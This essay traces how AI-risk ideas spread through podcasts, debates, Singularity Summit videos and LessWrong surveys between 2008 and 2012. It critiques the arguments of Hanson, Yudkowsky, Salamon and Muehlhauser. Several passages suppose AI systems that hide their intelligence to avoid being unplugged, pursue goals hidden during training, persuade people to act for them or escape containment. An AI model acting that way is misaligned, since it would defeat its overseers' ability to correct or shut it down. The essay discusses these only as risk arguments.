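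Hanson did not take much credit for either result, because "contrarians usually 'win' such debates". A LessWrong commenter suggested that contrarians win because most people have never heard a proper argument for their view. That could well explain the Caplan vote, where less than a fifth of the audience sided with Hanson at the start. It explains the Jane Street vote less well, because that audience was almost evenly divided before the debate.

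Larger events have also had trouble counting votes. At a public debate on AI risk in June 2023, the voting system broke down at the end and the audience had to vote later by email, so the reported shift toward the skeptics may partly reflect who replied.

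## Interview podcasts on philosophy and on the singularity

Six months before the Jane Street debate, Hanson explained his view of the singularity to the economist Russ Roberts on the economics podcast EconTalk. Hanson was the only guest, and Roberts had no rival theory to defend. The episode runs 97 minutes, according to the EconTalk archive (2011). At Jane Street, Hanson shared about 90 minutes with Yudkowsky and the audience. A blogger at Econlib (2011) recommended the episode on 3 January, before finding time to listen to it.

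An interview of that length lets a guest lay out an argument from the beginning. How severely the argument is tested depends on what the host knows and thinks to ask.

### Hanson on EconTalk

The conversation began with the great jumps in economic growth, which Hanson had to cover quickly at Jane Street. *The Singularity and economic history* (2011), a blog post, praised this introduction but found little in the discussion that was new to people who had already thought about the singularity. Most commenters at Econlib were new to the subject. One called the talk excellent but wished Hanson had mentioned earlier that the first farmers seem to have been shorter and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, so a step forward can make people poorer. Another wasn't sure, after listening for about an hour, whether Hanson or Kurzweil had invented the idea.

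Roberts told his listeners that it might all sound crazy but that Hanson made it "actually sound plausible". Hanson wrote in *Roberts On Robots* that Roberts had two main doubts, the first about copying brains. Hanson argued that a brain is many cells signaling one another, so a good enough model of the cells and their connections must behave as the brain does. Roberts answered that not everyone accepts that the brain is purely physical, and that as a religious person he could imagine something unobservable.

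That is a reason to doubt brain emulation only if the unobservable part affects what people do. The timing was easier to question. According to the blog post, Hanson was right that emulation was the most plausible near-term route to AI, but it might take much more than 50 years. Engineers have since built very capable AI without emulating a human brain.

Roberts's second doubt was about wages. Hanson said robots would rapidly lower pay for the tasks they did, as trillions of immigrants willing to work for a dollar an hour would. Roberts replied that new workers also raise the pay of people whose skills complement theirs. A commenter on Hanson's post added that wages had not noticeably dropped when machines replaced muscles around 1900, or when computers took over clerical work in the 1980s.

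These replies hold for machines that do part of a job. If a machine does nine tenths of the work for someone who earns $20 an hour, that person can finish ten times as many jobs by doing the last tenth, and may well earn more. But if a machine can do the whole job for $1 an hour, an employer has no reason to pay a person more than that. Hanson was discussing copies of human minds, which could in principle do the whole job, so earlier machines are a poor guide to their effect on wages.

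Roberts and his guest were both economists, and Roberts pressed hardest on economics. Neither of his main doubts was about whether the machines might kill people.

### Salamon and Anissimov on Philosophy Talk

Stanford philosophers John Perry and Ken Taylor hosted the public radio program Philosophy Talk. They recorded the episode *Turbo-Charging the Mind* in front of an audience at a theater in Berkeley, in or after April 2012. Their guest was Anna Salamon, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute.

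Before Salamon came on, the program played a taped report about robots in films, in which her colleague Michael Anissimov complained that Hollywood gave machines human emotions and made them too slow. He thought designers could leave out whatever makes people do nasty things, and he found the prospect of something much smarter than people "really exciting". Later in the program, Salamon put the chance of avoiding extinction at 40%. Nobody asked why two people from the same small institute sounded so different. They may not have disagreed, since Anissimov was describing what good engineering could achieve and Salamon was estimating how likely anyone was to achieve it.

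Salamon said she came to the subject as a graduate student with a thousand dollars to give away. She looked for the charity that would save the most lives per dollar, expected to choose aid to Africa, and was surprised to settle on the risks of future technology.

She defined intelligence as "cross-domain optimization power", Yudkowsky's phrase for the ability to achieve goals in many areas. The chess computer Deep Blue could achieve its goals on a chessboard but could not fetch milk from a refrigerator, which Perry had pointed out any five-year-old can do. She then argued that it is much harder to build a superintelligence with people's goals than one with arbitrary goals. She compared getting the right kind first to setting off the world's first bomb and hoping for an elephant-shaped blast.

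Perry's first objection was that AI researchers had been predicting the millennium forever. Salamon replied that only a minority had, and that Perry shouldn't believe AI was imminent now either, though it was hard to rule out. Like Horgan, Perry had objected to a forecast that his guest did not make.

Taylor then asked what the point of intelligence was without consciousness, emotion or lived experience. Salamon said that consciousness was a very interesting question but a separate one. She argued that the world of 2100 or 2200 will depend on which powers have goals and can achieve them, whether or not those powers are conscious. Yudkowsky had faced the same issue when he talked to Pigliucci. When an audience member said he had trouble separating consciousness from intelligence, Salamon gave the example of evolution, which finds designs that suit their surroundings by blind trial and error.

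The hosts raised stronger objections about goals. Salamon used Yudkowsky's example of Gandhi and the pill to argue that a superintelligence would keep the goals it started with, provided it met "certain assumptions". Perry granted that this was probably true of Gandhi but not of institutions. He gave the example of a government that goes to war for one reason, finds that the reason was mistaken, and declares success for another. Taylor added that it is good that people can change their ends. These objections are serious because an AI might be more like a government than like Gandhi. But Taylor then invited questions from the audience, so Salamon never had to answer, and nobody asked her what the assumptions were.

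Taylor also proposed a law against building machines that can set their own ends. Salamon said that people had often suggested this, but that engineers have no clear line between a tool and something with ends of its own. She gave the example of evolution, which in effect designed humans to spread their genes and gave them desires that served this purpose. Intelligent humans then found ways, such as artificial flavors and birth control, to satisfy those desires without serving the purpose. Her example shows that installing a desire can lead to unwanted behavior, but not that a machine built only to answer questions would start acting by itself.

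Taylor came back to that kind of machine a little later, imagining a superhuman calculator that would work out how to reach an end but leave people to choose it. Without pausing, he then asked why beings that did choose their own ends would put up with humans, and Salamon answered only that question. She could have responded to the calculator idea by saying that people might carry out plans too complicated for them to check, or that someone else would build a machine that acted. In a debate, an opponent who had proposed the calculator would probably have insisted on a reply.

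### The 40% estimate

Salamon called her 40% "a made-up number with thought behind it". Taylor, who had joked that it was pretty optimistic, asked where it came from. He argued that people must first solve the technical problem and then handle the technology wisely, so the two chances have to be multiplied. If the first chance is 80%, the second must be 50% to give 40% overall, but Taylor thought the second was extremely low. If the second is 10%, the overall chance is 8%.

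Salamon gave Taylor several reasons for hope. AI was probably not close, so people would have time to think. Nobody would profit from an AI that killed everyone, whereas the Nazis would have profited from getting the atomic bomb first. Taylor answered that people act on what they believe they will gain, and those beliefs are often false. He was right, since two rivals will race toward disaster if each thinks its own AI is safe.

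She gave her main reason last, saying that people did not need a coordinated global solution or world peace because "you just need the first superintelligence to be good". This answers Taylor's multiplication because it requires one team to be competent rather than the whole world to be wise, but it works only if the first superintelligence can stop every bad one that comes later. Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated for ninety minutes at Jane Street whether a first mover could get that far ahead. Taylor thanked her "on that optimistic thought" and ended the radio interview.

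Just before this, an audience member, Barbara from Dixon, had observed that people were pouring human intelligence into servers every day through Facebook, Twitter and digital libraries, and asked whether it could evolve into an intelligence of its own. The hosts took her to mean the network itself. Salamon replied that the global economy can also be thought of as pursuing goals, but moves much more slowly than a superintelligence would. Barbara's question was farsighted, because companies have since trained language models on enormous quantities of text that people put online, though the network itself has not become intelligent.

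### Conversations from the Pale Blue Dot

None of the first 13 episodes of Luke Muehlhauser's podcast, *Conversations from the Pale Blue Dot*, was about AI. Ubook's audio listing describes it as an interfaith interview show about the divide between Christianity and atheism. In the first episode, on 6 January 2009, Muehlhauser told how he had lost his faith. Over the next year, he interviewed a defender of the resurrection for almost two and a half hours, several atheist philosophers, and the Christian leader who had mentored him in his last year as a believer.

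The show appealed to people who already followed philosophy of religion. In *lukeprogs excellent podcast* (2010), the blogger exapologist called it required listening. Secular Frontier's *Conversations from the Pale Blue Dot* (2010) also recommended it, though it noted that the sound was not always good and that Muehlhauser sometimes forgot to turn off the introductory music. It called him a good interviewer and said his discussions went deeper than most others in the medium.

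Yudkowsky was a guest on a later episode. Muehlhauser recommended it for people who would not read a long article online but would listen to a podcast on the way to work. Much of it was familiar to readers of Yudkowsky's essays, but it gave regular listeners, who came to the show for its arguments about God, a chance to hear about his ideas. It ended with his plans for a book on how to change one's mind.

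### How Muehlhauser came to lead the institute

Muehlhauser, the son of a Minnesota pastor, stopped believing in God in 2007 and started a blog, Common Sense Atheism. Reading about why people believe false things led him to LessWrong, where he found I. J. Good's paragraph about the intelligence explosion. He spent a week looking up counterarguments and concluded that the explosion was nearly inevitable if science kept progressing, which made everything else he could work on seem trivial to him.

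Anissimov, who interviewed Muehlhauser for MIRI (2011), said the institute noticed him because his writing on LessWrong had very quickly earned more than 10,000 karma points, the votes readers give to posts and comments. Muehlhauser assumed he wasn't special enough to apply for an unpaid fellowship there until Louie Helm, a volunteer, called him on Skype and talked him into it. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Muehlhauser recounted going from intern to researcher to executive director within nine months of first contacting the institute. He moved to the Bay Area in April 2011 and became a paid researcher that September. The institute needed someone to run it because its president, Michael Vassar, was starting a medical company. Muehlhauser ran it until 2015, and *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* reports that he got credit for turning it around.

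Muehlhauser's life story made him a sympathetic guest, but it also invited the charge that AI risk was a religion. He included the story in *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, his online introduction to the subject, because he thought it was some evidence about how readers should respond to the rest. On the *Facing the Intelligence Explosion discussion page*, a reader worried that including it would distract people from the argument, especially since "it's like a religion" was the most common criticism. The story is not much evidence about whether an intelligence explosion will happen, but a skeptic could use it to say he had exchanged one total commitment for another, and a supporter could reply that he had already given up a cherished belief when the evidence went against it, which few people do.

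Anissimov's 30-question interview with Muehlhauser, which the institute published in writing, shows how little an interviewer challenges a guest who is a colleague. When Anissimov asked why people couldn't just unplug a dangerous AI, Muehlhauser answered that it would hide how intelligent it was. He added that other teams would be only a few months or years behind the first, so people could not keep unplugging dangerous AIs forever and would need a Friendly AI to protect them. Anissimov did not ask how a Friendly AI would gain control before the other teams caught up. Salamon's hope that only the first superintelligence has to be good also depends on it gaining control in time.

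Muehlhauser also told him that a safe AI would have to make decisions in a way clear enough to test mathematically. This probably meant using decision theory, the mathematics of choosing well, instead of "a relatively opaque neural nets mechanism". Neural networks have since produced powerful AI first, and researchers still struggle to tell what goes on inside them.

### The Future and You

Listeners to shows about the singularity already knew the term, so guests could skip some of the introduction. Stephen Euin Cobb, host of The Future and You, interviewed Yudkowsky for half an hour at the Singularity Summit in New York on 4 October 2009. The notes to the *October 28, 2009 Episode* list three topics about AI and five about human rationality, including what percentage of people are rational and how listeners could become more rational. If each topic got equal time, Yudkowsky had less than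 four minutes to discuss his odds of success with Friendly AI.

The third AI topic was the danger of building AI by evolving software, in which a computer makes many variants of a program, keeps those that score best on some test, and repeats. Salamon's example of birth control shows one reason for worry. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, but many use birth control because they want other things. Similarly, a program selected for behaving well during the process may have other goals.

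Muehlhauser later gave a reason for the attention to rationality. Nobody can try an intelligence explosion a dozen times and learn from the failures, he said, so people have to reason their way to the right answer beforehand. That is a fair argument for teaching people to think clearly, and also for a host to spend longer on the reasoning behind the forecast, since no experiment can correct the forecast in time.

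### Singularity 1 on 1

Nikola Danaylov called himself Socrates on his show, Singularity 1 on 1, which he released as audio and video. In *John Horgan On The End Of Science*, Danaylov (2010) wrote that the host asks questions, the guests answer, and the listeners make up their own minds. He said he had opinions but did not think anyone should put much value in them.

Danaylov invited Horgan, perhaps the best-known critic of the singularity, as a contrast to his previous guest, Jason Silva, who had passionately defended it and expected humanity to conquer death. Danaylov deserves credit for giving a critic a whole episode on a show for enthusiasts. Unlike in a debate, though, neither guest had to answer the other, so someone could hear both episodes without learning whether Silva had a reply to Horgan's best point.

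In January 2012, Danaylov published a 56-minute interview with Muehlhauser, whom he considered one of the clearest speakers he had ever hosted. They discussed Muehlhauser's religious upbringing, the institute, the chances of surviving the singularity, and the criticisms that the movement was a "religion for geeks" and that Muehlhauser had no university degree. In *Luke Muehlhauser*, Danaylov (2012) picked out a favorite quotation, which began "Superhuman AI is coming this century" and went on to say that by default it would be disastrous. He used only the first sentence as the episode's title.

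That sentence was also much firmer than Muehlhauser's remark to Anissimov four months earlier that predicting the timing of future technology can be difficult.

Muehlhauser also answered questions about credentials in his video for LessWrong readers. One reader asked whether having a former intern in charge would hurt the institute's standing. "Not really," he said, because the institute put people where they could do the most good, however long they had been there. It also did not require its researchers to have doctorates. He had once wanted the institute to publish in mainstream journals, partly for credibility, but changed his mind after moving to the Bay Area. Journals took four months to two years, reviewers disliked ideas that sounded weird, and more people read Yudkowsky's blog posts anyway. He estimated that 30 to 40 papers still needed writing up.

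These are good reasons for a small group in a hurry, but they don't help a listener who can't judge the mathematics and wants to know whether anyone independent has checked it. A degree would not have settled that, since plenty of people with doctorates are wrong about AI. It would have been more useful to ask which outside experts had studied the institute's argument closely and where they thought it was weakest. Muehlhauser could have named Hanson, for example.

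Danaylov found Hanson difficult to challenge. After their first interview, he wrote under the name Socrates that he had struggled to keep up, partly because he had last studied economics more than a decade earlier. He called his performance poor. He planned to bring Hanson back to discuss Hanson's forthcoming book on brain emulations.

Danaylov (2013), in *Robin Hanson (part 2): Social Science or Extremist Politics in Disguise?!*, called the second interview, in February 2013, by far the most vigorous debate ever on the show and said he had rarely disagreed more with a guest. To explain why he got so fired up, he quoted John Maynard Keynes's remark that the world is ruled by little else than the ideas of economists and political philosophers. Danaylov no longer treated his own opinions as beside the point, but the title suggests it was Hanson's politics that provoked him.

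## Conference talks and question sessions posted as video

Cobb recorded his podcast interview with Yudkowsky at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York, where the organizers also filmed the talks. Myers (2009) reported in the Forbes article *Machine Intelligence* that more than 800 people attended and that a weekend ticket cost $498. Most of the talks were available online about five weeks later.

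### How the talks got online

The 2009 Singularity Summit took place on 3 and 4 October, and the host began by promising the audience that videos would go on the web. On 10 November, The New Atlantis (2009), a journal about technology and society, linked to them and noted that a few were still missing. The videos of the 2008 Summit, also held in October, took longer. Modha (2009) announced in *Videos from Singularity Summit 2008* on 13 February 2009 that the talks, including his own on brain research at IBM, were online.

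The videos were scattered until late 2011, when the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* collected links to six years of them. MIRI's later index, *Singularity Summit*, adds audio files of most talks and transcripts of some.

AI risk was one topic among many at the Summits, and its share varied from year to year. In 2007, Yudkowsky spoke on "The Challenge of Friendly AI" and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro on self-improving AI. MIRI lists 15 recordings for 2008, and none of their titles mentions Friendly AI or any danger from AI. Topics that year included personal genomics and prize competitions. The 31 recordings for 2009 include talks on electric cars, quantum computing and breeding long-lived flies.

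Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, spoke at the first Summit in 2006 on AI and existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. He had said much less about AI a year earlier at TED, a conference that also posts its talks online. There he described three big problems for humanity: death, existential risk, and the fact that life is usually much less wonderful than it could be. In July 2011, Bostrom's research group, the Future of Humanity Institute, posted videos of its Winter Intelligence Conference, an academic meeting about intelligence in general.

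### Salamon's opening talk

Salamon opened the 2009 Summit with its most direct case for AI risk. *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, a rough transcript of the talk, begins with how little anyone can know about future AI. There are so many possible kinds of mind, she said, that talking about all the nonhuman ones is like talking about every food that isn't a pineapple. She still defended four claims about them.

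Her first claim was that intelligence can transform the world, because an intelligent agent can turn a little power into a lot. An AI that controlled only the pixels on a screen could persuade people to act for it.

She then argued that the change might be sudden. Building the first digital mind would be hard, but making more would only require copying it, and if it could run on an ordinary computer, there could soon be billions. Researchers could also edit such a mind and test the result in minutes, whereas it takes about 20 years to see how a child turns out.

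Her third claim was that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would kill everyone. She argued that whatever an AI wants, the present arrangement of matter, which includes people, is unlikely to be the best one for getting it. She doubted that an AI would keep humans as trading partners, because it could design better ones. She also doubted that it would ignore people as people ignore ants, since humans have left less and less of nature alone as they have found more uses for it.

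Finally, she claimed that a controlled intelligence explosion could save everything people care about. Engineers would have to design one mind that they could predict, and get it right the first time, but they would not have to predict every possible mind.

The third claim is the most important and the least secure. Salamon argued from the range of possible goals, but engineers try to build machines that do what people want rather than picking goals at random, so the minds they build may differ from a typical possible mind. To answer this objection, she needed to show that goals close to what people want would also lead to disaster. She touched on the problem when she mentioned folktales in which people end up frozen in a pleasant but permanent state. Khan (2009), in *Singularity Summit 2009*, a blog post for Discover magazine, found the end of her talk hurried and wondered whether the audience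 had missed some points.

Another speaker, Stephen Wolfram, the creator of the software Mathematica, disagreed with her. Ross's *Singularity Summit 2009* includes an extract from a review in which Stuart Fox of Popular Science describes Wolfram's views. Wolfram expected AI to come from searching through the set of all possible programs, and he wasn't worried that it would threaten humanity, because it would exist only to find new knowledge and killing people would not help it do that. Salamon's talk supports the reply that Mitchell Porter had given on Aaronson's blog, that even a machine with a harmless goal could benefit from more computers and might turn the matter around it into them. But Salamon and Wolfram spoke in separate sessions, so a viewer had to watch both videos and put the argument together.

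### Yudkowsky on bias and the reporter's reply

Yudkowsky's talk on the second day, "Cognitive Biases and Giant Risks", was about why people neglect threats to human survival in general. Most of it was already in his book chapter *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006). One reviewer in Ross's collection thought the talk showed the dangers of mishandling AI, but the much fuller account that The New Atlantis published during the meeting doesn't mention AI among his examples.

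He described several errors in judging risk. People overestimate deaths from homicide relative to deaths from stomach cancer. Nobody remembers an extinction, and few people can picture future technology or feel the difference between a large disaster and a vastly larger one. People in a crowd are also less likely to help someone in trouble. He asked why the country spends millions on football and so little on threats to its existence, and concluded that people are crazy.

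Ari N. Schulman, who covered the Summit for The New Atlantis, found Yudkowsky condescending and called one of his examples ridiculous. The example concerned the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking that added details make a story more probable, which Yudkowsky later pointed out to Horgan. Schulman argued that it is rational to believe a story more readily when it gives a cause, because effects have causes. But a cause can make a story easier to believe without making it more probable. "A stolen virus escapes and kills millions" cannot be more likely than "a virus kills millions", because whenever the first happens, so does the second.

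The fallacy is also a reason to doubt some stories about AI. By Yudkowsky's own account of bias, his listeners at Jane Street two years later should have been careful not to judge his story of an AI ordering proteins by email more likely because it was vivid. Bias can make people overlook a real danger or believe in an imaginary one, so a list of biases can't establish that AI is dangerous.

Schulman had three broader objections. The first was that people disagree about what counts as an existential threat, which he thought was a question of values for politics, not scientists, to settle. He also considered Yudkowsky's picture of human stupidity far too simple. Finally, he wrote that people would lose sight of what they live for if they spent all their money on preventing extinction.

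The first objection conflates how much a society should pay for safety, which is a question of values, with whether an asteroid or an AI could kill everyone, which is not. The third objects to a proposal Yudkowsky did not make in the talk. He complained about how little money went to these threats, but did not ask for all money to go to them.

*Yet More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit*, a post from the Foresight Institute, a technology think tank, drew the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. It argues that poor human decision-making is one of the best reasons to build AI as fast as possible, because even a mediocre machine could do better: "It's a low bar." This would follow if the machine had good goals and reasoned better than people. Salamon had argued on day one that the real problem was the goals, and a machine that reasons well in pursuit of bad goals is more dangerous than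 one that reasons badly. Someone who watched only Yudkowsky's video would not have heard that argument.

### A calculation at the end of the Summit

Salamon also gave the closing talk, a back-of-the-envelope calculation of the value of thinking about AI. According to The New Atlantis, she put the number of lives affected at about 7 billion and the risk from AI at 7%, which Schulman took to mean a 7% chance of the world ending. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of 490 million lives. If, hypothetically, a million dollars of research reduced the risk by a millionth of its size, it would save 490 lives on average, at about $2,000 each.

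Schulman found the whole exercise absurd but did not say which number was wrong. The most doubtful number is the one invented here, how much research reduces the risk, because nobody knew how to measure it. If the true reduction were a thousand times smaller, saving each life would cost about $2 million. Salamon's 7% was also doubtful, since her later estimate on Philosophy Talk was far more pessimistic, even if it also covered other dangers.

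In November, Schulman recommended the videos of talks by Chalmers, Wolfram and the investor Peter Thiel as the best and named three more as worthwhile or entertaining. He left out Yudkowsky and Salamon. His selection still included some discussion of AI risk, since Chalmers proposed developing AI inside a sealed simulated world so that it could not escape.

Schulman's main complaint about the Summit was that it had too little conversation. In a wrap-up reprinted in *Singularity Summit Postscript* (2009), he wrote that attendees were most excited during the breaks and that many were frustrated that they could not ask questions. He thought print and the internet were better ways to convey many of the facts. Khan admitted that he went mostly to socialize. Video viewers could follow the lectures as well as anyone in the hall, but they missed the conversations that many attendees had come for.

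### The Agenda

Later that month, Yudkowsky joined a panel on *The Agenda with Steve Paikin*, a current-affairs program on the Canadian broadcaster TVO. The panel also included Michael Belfiore, the Cornell roboticist Hod Lipson and the science-fiction writer Cory Doctorow. The recording is in the archive of the Perimeter Institute, a Canadian physics center, where it is cited much like an academic talk, as Belfiore, Lipson and colleagues (2009).

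Perimeter Institute's *The Agenda with Steve Paikin* (2009) describes a program about robots, with a live studio audience, on the evening of 22 October. The panel was to discuss how robotics would change people's lives, whether AI would speed up human evolution, and why anyone would want a more robotized society. The announcement also included the question of whether people had any choice in the matter, which comes closest to AI risk but could equally have led to a discussion of jobs.

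### Thirty answers for LessWrong

In his next videos, Yudkowsky answered questions from LessWrong readers. A user, MikeGR, proposed the video question session on 29 October 2009 and opened a thread for questions on 11 November. The rules in *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky* allowed one question per comment, so that readers could vote on each separately, and let Yudkowsky ignore any he didn't want to answer. The thread drew more than 650 comments. Yudkowsky filmed his replies on 11 December, skipping some popular questions, and MikeGR posted 30 of the replies in January 2010.

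About a dozen of Yudkowsky's answers concerned AI or the Singularity Institute. In others, he discussed his IQ, his parents' religion and his liking for anime. His longest answer was to a question prompted by a panel at the Summit, where he had said that people should do what needs doing even if they would enjoy something else more, and Thiel had wished that string theorists would switch to AI or aging. A reader asked whether the only legitimate occupations left were working on the singularity and getting rich on Wall Street to pay for it. MikeGR posted the answer on Vimeo because YouTube did not accept videos longer than ten minutes, as he explained in *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky*.

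Yudkowsky essentially said yes. "This is crunch time for the entire human species," he said, comparing the present to the hour before a final exam. He said someone earning $500,000 a year should perhaps live on $100,000 instead of $50,000, but only because a more bearable life would encourage others to donate too. He argued that nothing people enjoy today could justify giving up any part of the civilization that might one day fill the galaxy. He then admitted that he could not live by that, and that very few people could.

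Schulman's objection about losing sight of life applies much better to this answer than to the Summit talk. Yudkowsky's reasoning also depends on how likely a donation is to change the outcome, and he gave no estimate. He limited the claim to modest sums. If billions of dollars suddenly went into Friendly AI, he said, most of the money would produce noise, because few people can work well on a problem when they can't quickly find out they are wrong.

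Yudkowsky admitted that he had made little progress. He described three steps: work out what the problem is, understand it, and solve it. After a summer's work with his colleague Marcello Herreshoff, he had made some progress on the second step. They could now state precisely what they wanted to do and why the obvious method failed. He preferred not to discuss most of their results, and a reader wondered whether this was because the ideas were dangerous or unimpressive. Yudkowsky knew of nobody who could take over if a meteorite killed him, so Herreshoff would have the job of recognizing a successor.

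When asked how soon dangerous AI might arrive, he refused to give dates or probabilities, because he would be making them up. He said his behavior suggested that he did not expect to die of it tomorrow and did not think the world could safely wait until 2050. He was more willing to guess who would build it. He put commercial groups first, including startups, hedge funds and Google, followed by universities and then the military. That guess has held up well so far, since the strongest public models of 2026 come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

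Viewers could learn much more about the Institute from these answers than from a 20-minute talk on bias. But Yudkowsky recorded them alone, so nobody could ask follow-up questions, and he chose which questions to leave out, including Hanson's question about why most academic experts who had considered Yudkowsky's main arguments did not agree with them.

Yudkowsky dealt with it in the comments instead, in an exchange that does not appear in the videos. He replied, "Who's considered my main arguments besides you?" Hanson suggested the members of a recent panel on the long-term future of AI, organized by the main American society of AI researchers. Yudkowsky suspected that the panelists had made snap judgments. He said he would take notice of anyone who broke the problem into parts and analyzed them, and gave Chalmers's Summit talk as an example of an outsider doing this. Hanson thought the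 views of distinguished experts deserved some weight even if they had not shown their reasoning.

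## Who watched and listened, and what they did next

Bloggingheads.tv drew about 150,000 visitors a month in November 2006, according to The New York Sun. That is the closest published figure for the audience of Yudkowsky's dialogues there, but it is a weak guide because he first appeared on the site 19 months later and most of the site was about politics.

A monthly total for the whole site would not give the audience of one episode, even if it came from the right date. Suppose the site posted 20 conversations in a month and each of its 150,000 visitors watched two. The average conversation would have 15,000 viewers, but the political ones could easily take most of the views and leave a talk about AI with one or two thousand. The Lanier dialogue went up three days before the 2008 presidential election. But a guess based on the old total could also be too low, because the site had grown since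 2006 and The New York Times had begun showing excerpts.

Some viewers were also already familiar with the subject. Wright told the Sun that popular bloggers tend to have followers who are curious about what the bloggers look like. Yudkowsky announced his dialogues on his own blog, so some of the audience probably already read him.

No download or view counts from before 2014 have turned up for the podcasts or the Summit videos, though the hosts may have kept private ones. After his first fundraising campaign, Danaylov (2012) thanked supporters in a post titled "We May Not Have The Quantity (Yet), But We Certainly Have The Quality". The title hints at a small audience, though he may have meant donors rather than listeners.

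The view counters on surviving copies don't show how many people watched when a video was new, because they also include all later views. If a video had 1,000 views in its first year and 3,000 in each of the next 16, its counter would now read 49,000, and only about 2% of those views would date from the first year. The counter on a copy uploaded years later leaves out any earlier views of the original.

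### Viewers who followed the videos further

The clearest case of a viewer who followed the video to Yudkowsky's blog and stayed is in the comments under the Lanier dialogue. A first-time visitor from Bloggingheads told Yudkowsky that he had gained a regular reader.

He did not win over the new reader, who asked whether he had considered that AI research needs a lot of money, which might dry up if energy ran short or a nuclear war broke out. After a quick reply, the reader still thought such problems might stop the research before it produced anything able to solve them, and was more concerned with designing "a benevolent agrarian revolution".

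The viewer who became more sympathetic to AI people after watching Lanier sympathized with the "efforts of strong AI people" and not with anyone's warning about the result, so this viewer was not a convert either. The viewer also wanted to hear someone defend a time frame, since AI could be ten years away or a few thousand and the question did not seem decidable. Lanier's performance was not evidence about the time frame.

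Danaylov watched videos of earlier Summits before he went to one in person. In *The Complete 2011 Singularity Summit Video Collection* (2011), he called watching them the second-best option and the 2011 event a blast. He was already hosting a show about the singularity by 2010, so the videos may have done more to sustain his interest than to create it.

### The LessWrong surveys

LessWrong readers answered surveys about themselves in 2009, 2011 and 2012. The first, in spring 2009, had 166 respondents. *Survey Results* doesn't report how they had found the site, but it gives their average time in the community as 13.6 months. The average respondent had therefore joined around spring 2008, before Yudkowsky's first Bloggingheads dialogue that June. Others had joined later, and the videos could have brought in a few of them.

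The later surveys did ask how people had arrived. The table combines the answers in *2011 Survey Results* and *2012 Survey Results*. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* is Yudkowsky's fan fiction.

| How respondents found LessWrong | 2011 (1,090 responses) | 2012 (1,195 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| There since Overcoming Bias | 302 (27.7%) | 265 (22.4%) |
| Another blog or website | 259 (23.8%) | 23.5% |
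| *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* | 196 (18.0%) | 262 (22.1%) |
| A friend | 121 (11.1%) | 147 (12.4%) |
| A search engine | 96 (8.8%) | – |
| A class | 1 (0.1%) | – |
| Other or no answer | 115 (10.6%) | 19.6% |

Neither set of results has a category for video or podcasts. Someone who came that way may have written in an answer or may have been counted under one of the listed categories. For example, the viewer who followed Yudkowsky from Bloggingheads to Overcoming Bias in 2008 would count in 2011 as someone who had been there since Overcoming Bias. People in that category and readers of the fan fiction together made up 46% of the 2011 respondents, and the published results do not cover how they first found the blog or the story.

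In early 2012, a LessWrong user posted *poll method of recruitment* to ask how people had found the site. Commenters remembered links from blogs, forums, chat rooms and the website TV Tropes, but nobody mentioned a video or a podcast.

Respondents who had arrived through another blog or website could name it, and in 2011, 134 of the 259 did. The most common answer, given by 18 people, was Muehlhauser's blog Common Sense Atheism. If the 125 who didn't name a site followed the same pattern, about 35 people came from his blog, or 3% of all respondents. Some of them may have been podcast listeners, since Muehlhauser posted *Conversations from the Pale Blue Dot* on the blog, but he also wrote a great deal there.

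In 2012, the survey's organizer listed every site that had clearly sent at least three people. Common Sense Atheism and Hacker News, a site popular with programmers, sent 20 people each, and Aaronson's blog sent 4. Bloggingheads was not on the list. Adding the two years together would count many people twice, because 458 of the 2012 respondents had taken an earlier survey.

People gave fuller answers in *how did you come to find lesswrong*, a thread from late 2011 with 76 comments. One had gone from EconTalk to Overcoming Bias to LessWrong, but did not say which episode led them there. Four had followed Muehlhauser from his blog, and nobody seems to have named Bloggingheads. At least three had come through a webcomic, *Dresden Codak*. One of these readers was drawn in by the artist's remarks there about attending a Singularity Summit, not by a recording of it. The reader followed links to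 the speakers' websites and spent the next few months reading Yudkowsky's essays.

Many people needed more than one encounter with these ideas. One commenter found LessWrong through Aaronson's blog, looked at a couple of things and left, and returned only when a friend recommended the essays. Another used to read Yudkowsky's essays, resolve to remember them for life, and forget them as soon as they closed the browser, until they read the fan fiction. A video may have been an early step for some of these people, even if they didn't remember it.

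Their memories were not always accurate, either. One commenter recalled meeting Yudkowsky in January 2009 at a gathering for young people interested in cryonics, which means freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later. The commenter said he kept urging everyone to look at LessWrong, but the site did not open until weeks afterward. The commenter might have been the only one there who ever looked it up, which suggests that few people follow up even a personal recommendation.

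### The people who were put off

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who stayed interested. If 10,000 people watched a dialogue, 50 might become LessWrong readers, 500 might decide the subject was a cult, and the rest might forget about it. A survey of LessWrong readers could find the 50 but none of the 500, so the dialogue would look like a success, and it would look the same if 5,000 had decided the subject was a cult.

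A few irritated viewers said so on other sites, as Vladimir Levin did on Aaronson's blog. Most people who felt as he did presumably stopped watching without commenting anywhere.

Some of the people who stayed had doubts too. *2012 Survey Results* includes some respondents' descriptions of LessWrong in 140 characters or less. One wrote "Robot god apocalypse cult spinoff from Harry Potter" and another wrote "EY cult", using Yudkowsky's initials. But both visited the site often enough to notice a survey that was open for only 23 days, so they don't represent people who watched one video and never came back.

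The surveys also missed committed people. The organizer of the 2012 survey knew several people who had more or less built their lives around the community but had never filled in the survey. One friend spent her time in a LessWrong chat channel instead of on the site, and another mostly just went to meetups. If the recordings had drawn people straight into that social circle, the surveys might have missed them.

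### Belief, donations and research

People could become regular readers of LessWrong without accepting the warning about AI. The surveys give some idea of how many accepted it, but they don't link anyone's opinion to a recording.

In 2009, 85 of the 114 respondents who had an opinion, or about 75%, chose Yudkowsky's version of the singularity over Hanson's. Yudkowsky's readers were much friendlier to him than the Jane Street audience was two years later, but his writing is a more likely explanation than his videos, since the average respondent had read about half of Overcoming Bias.

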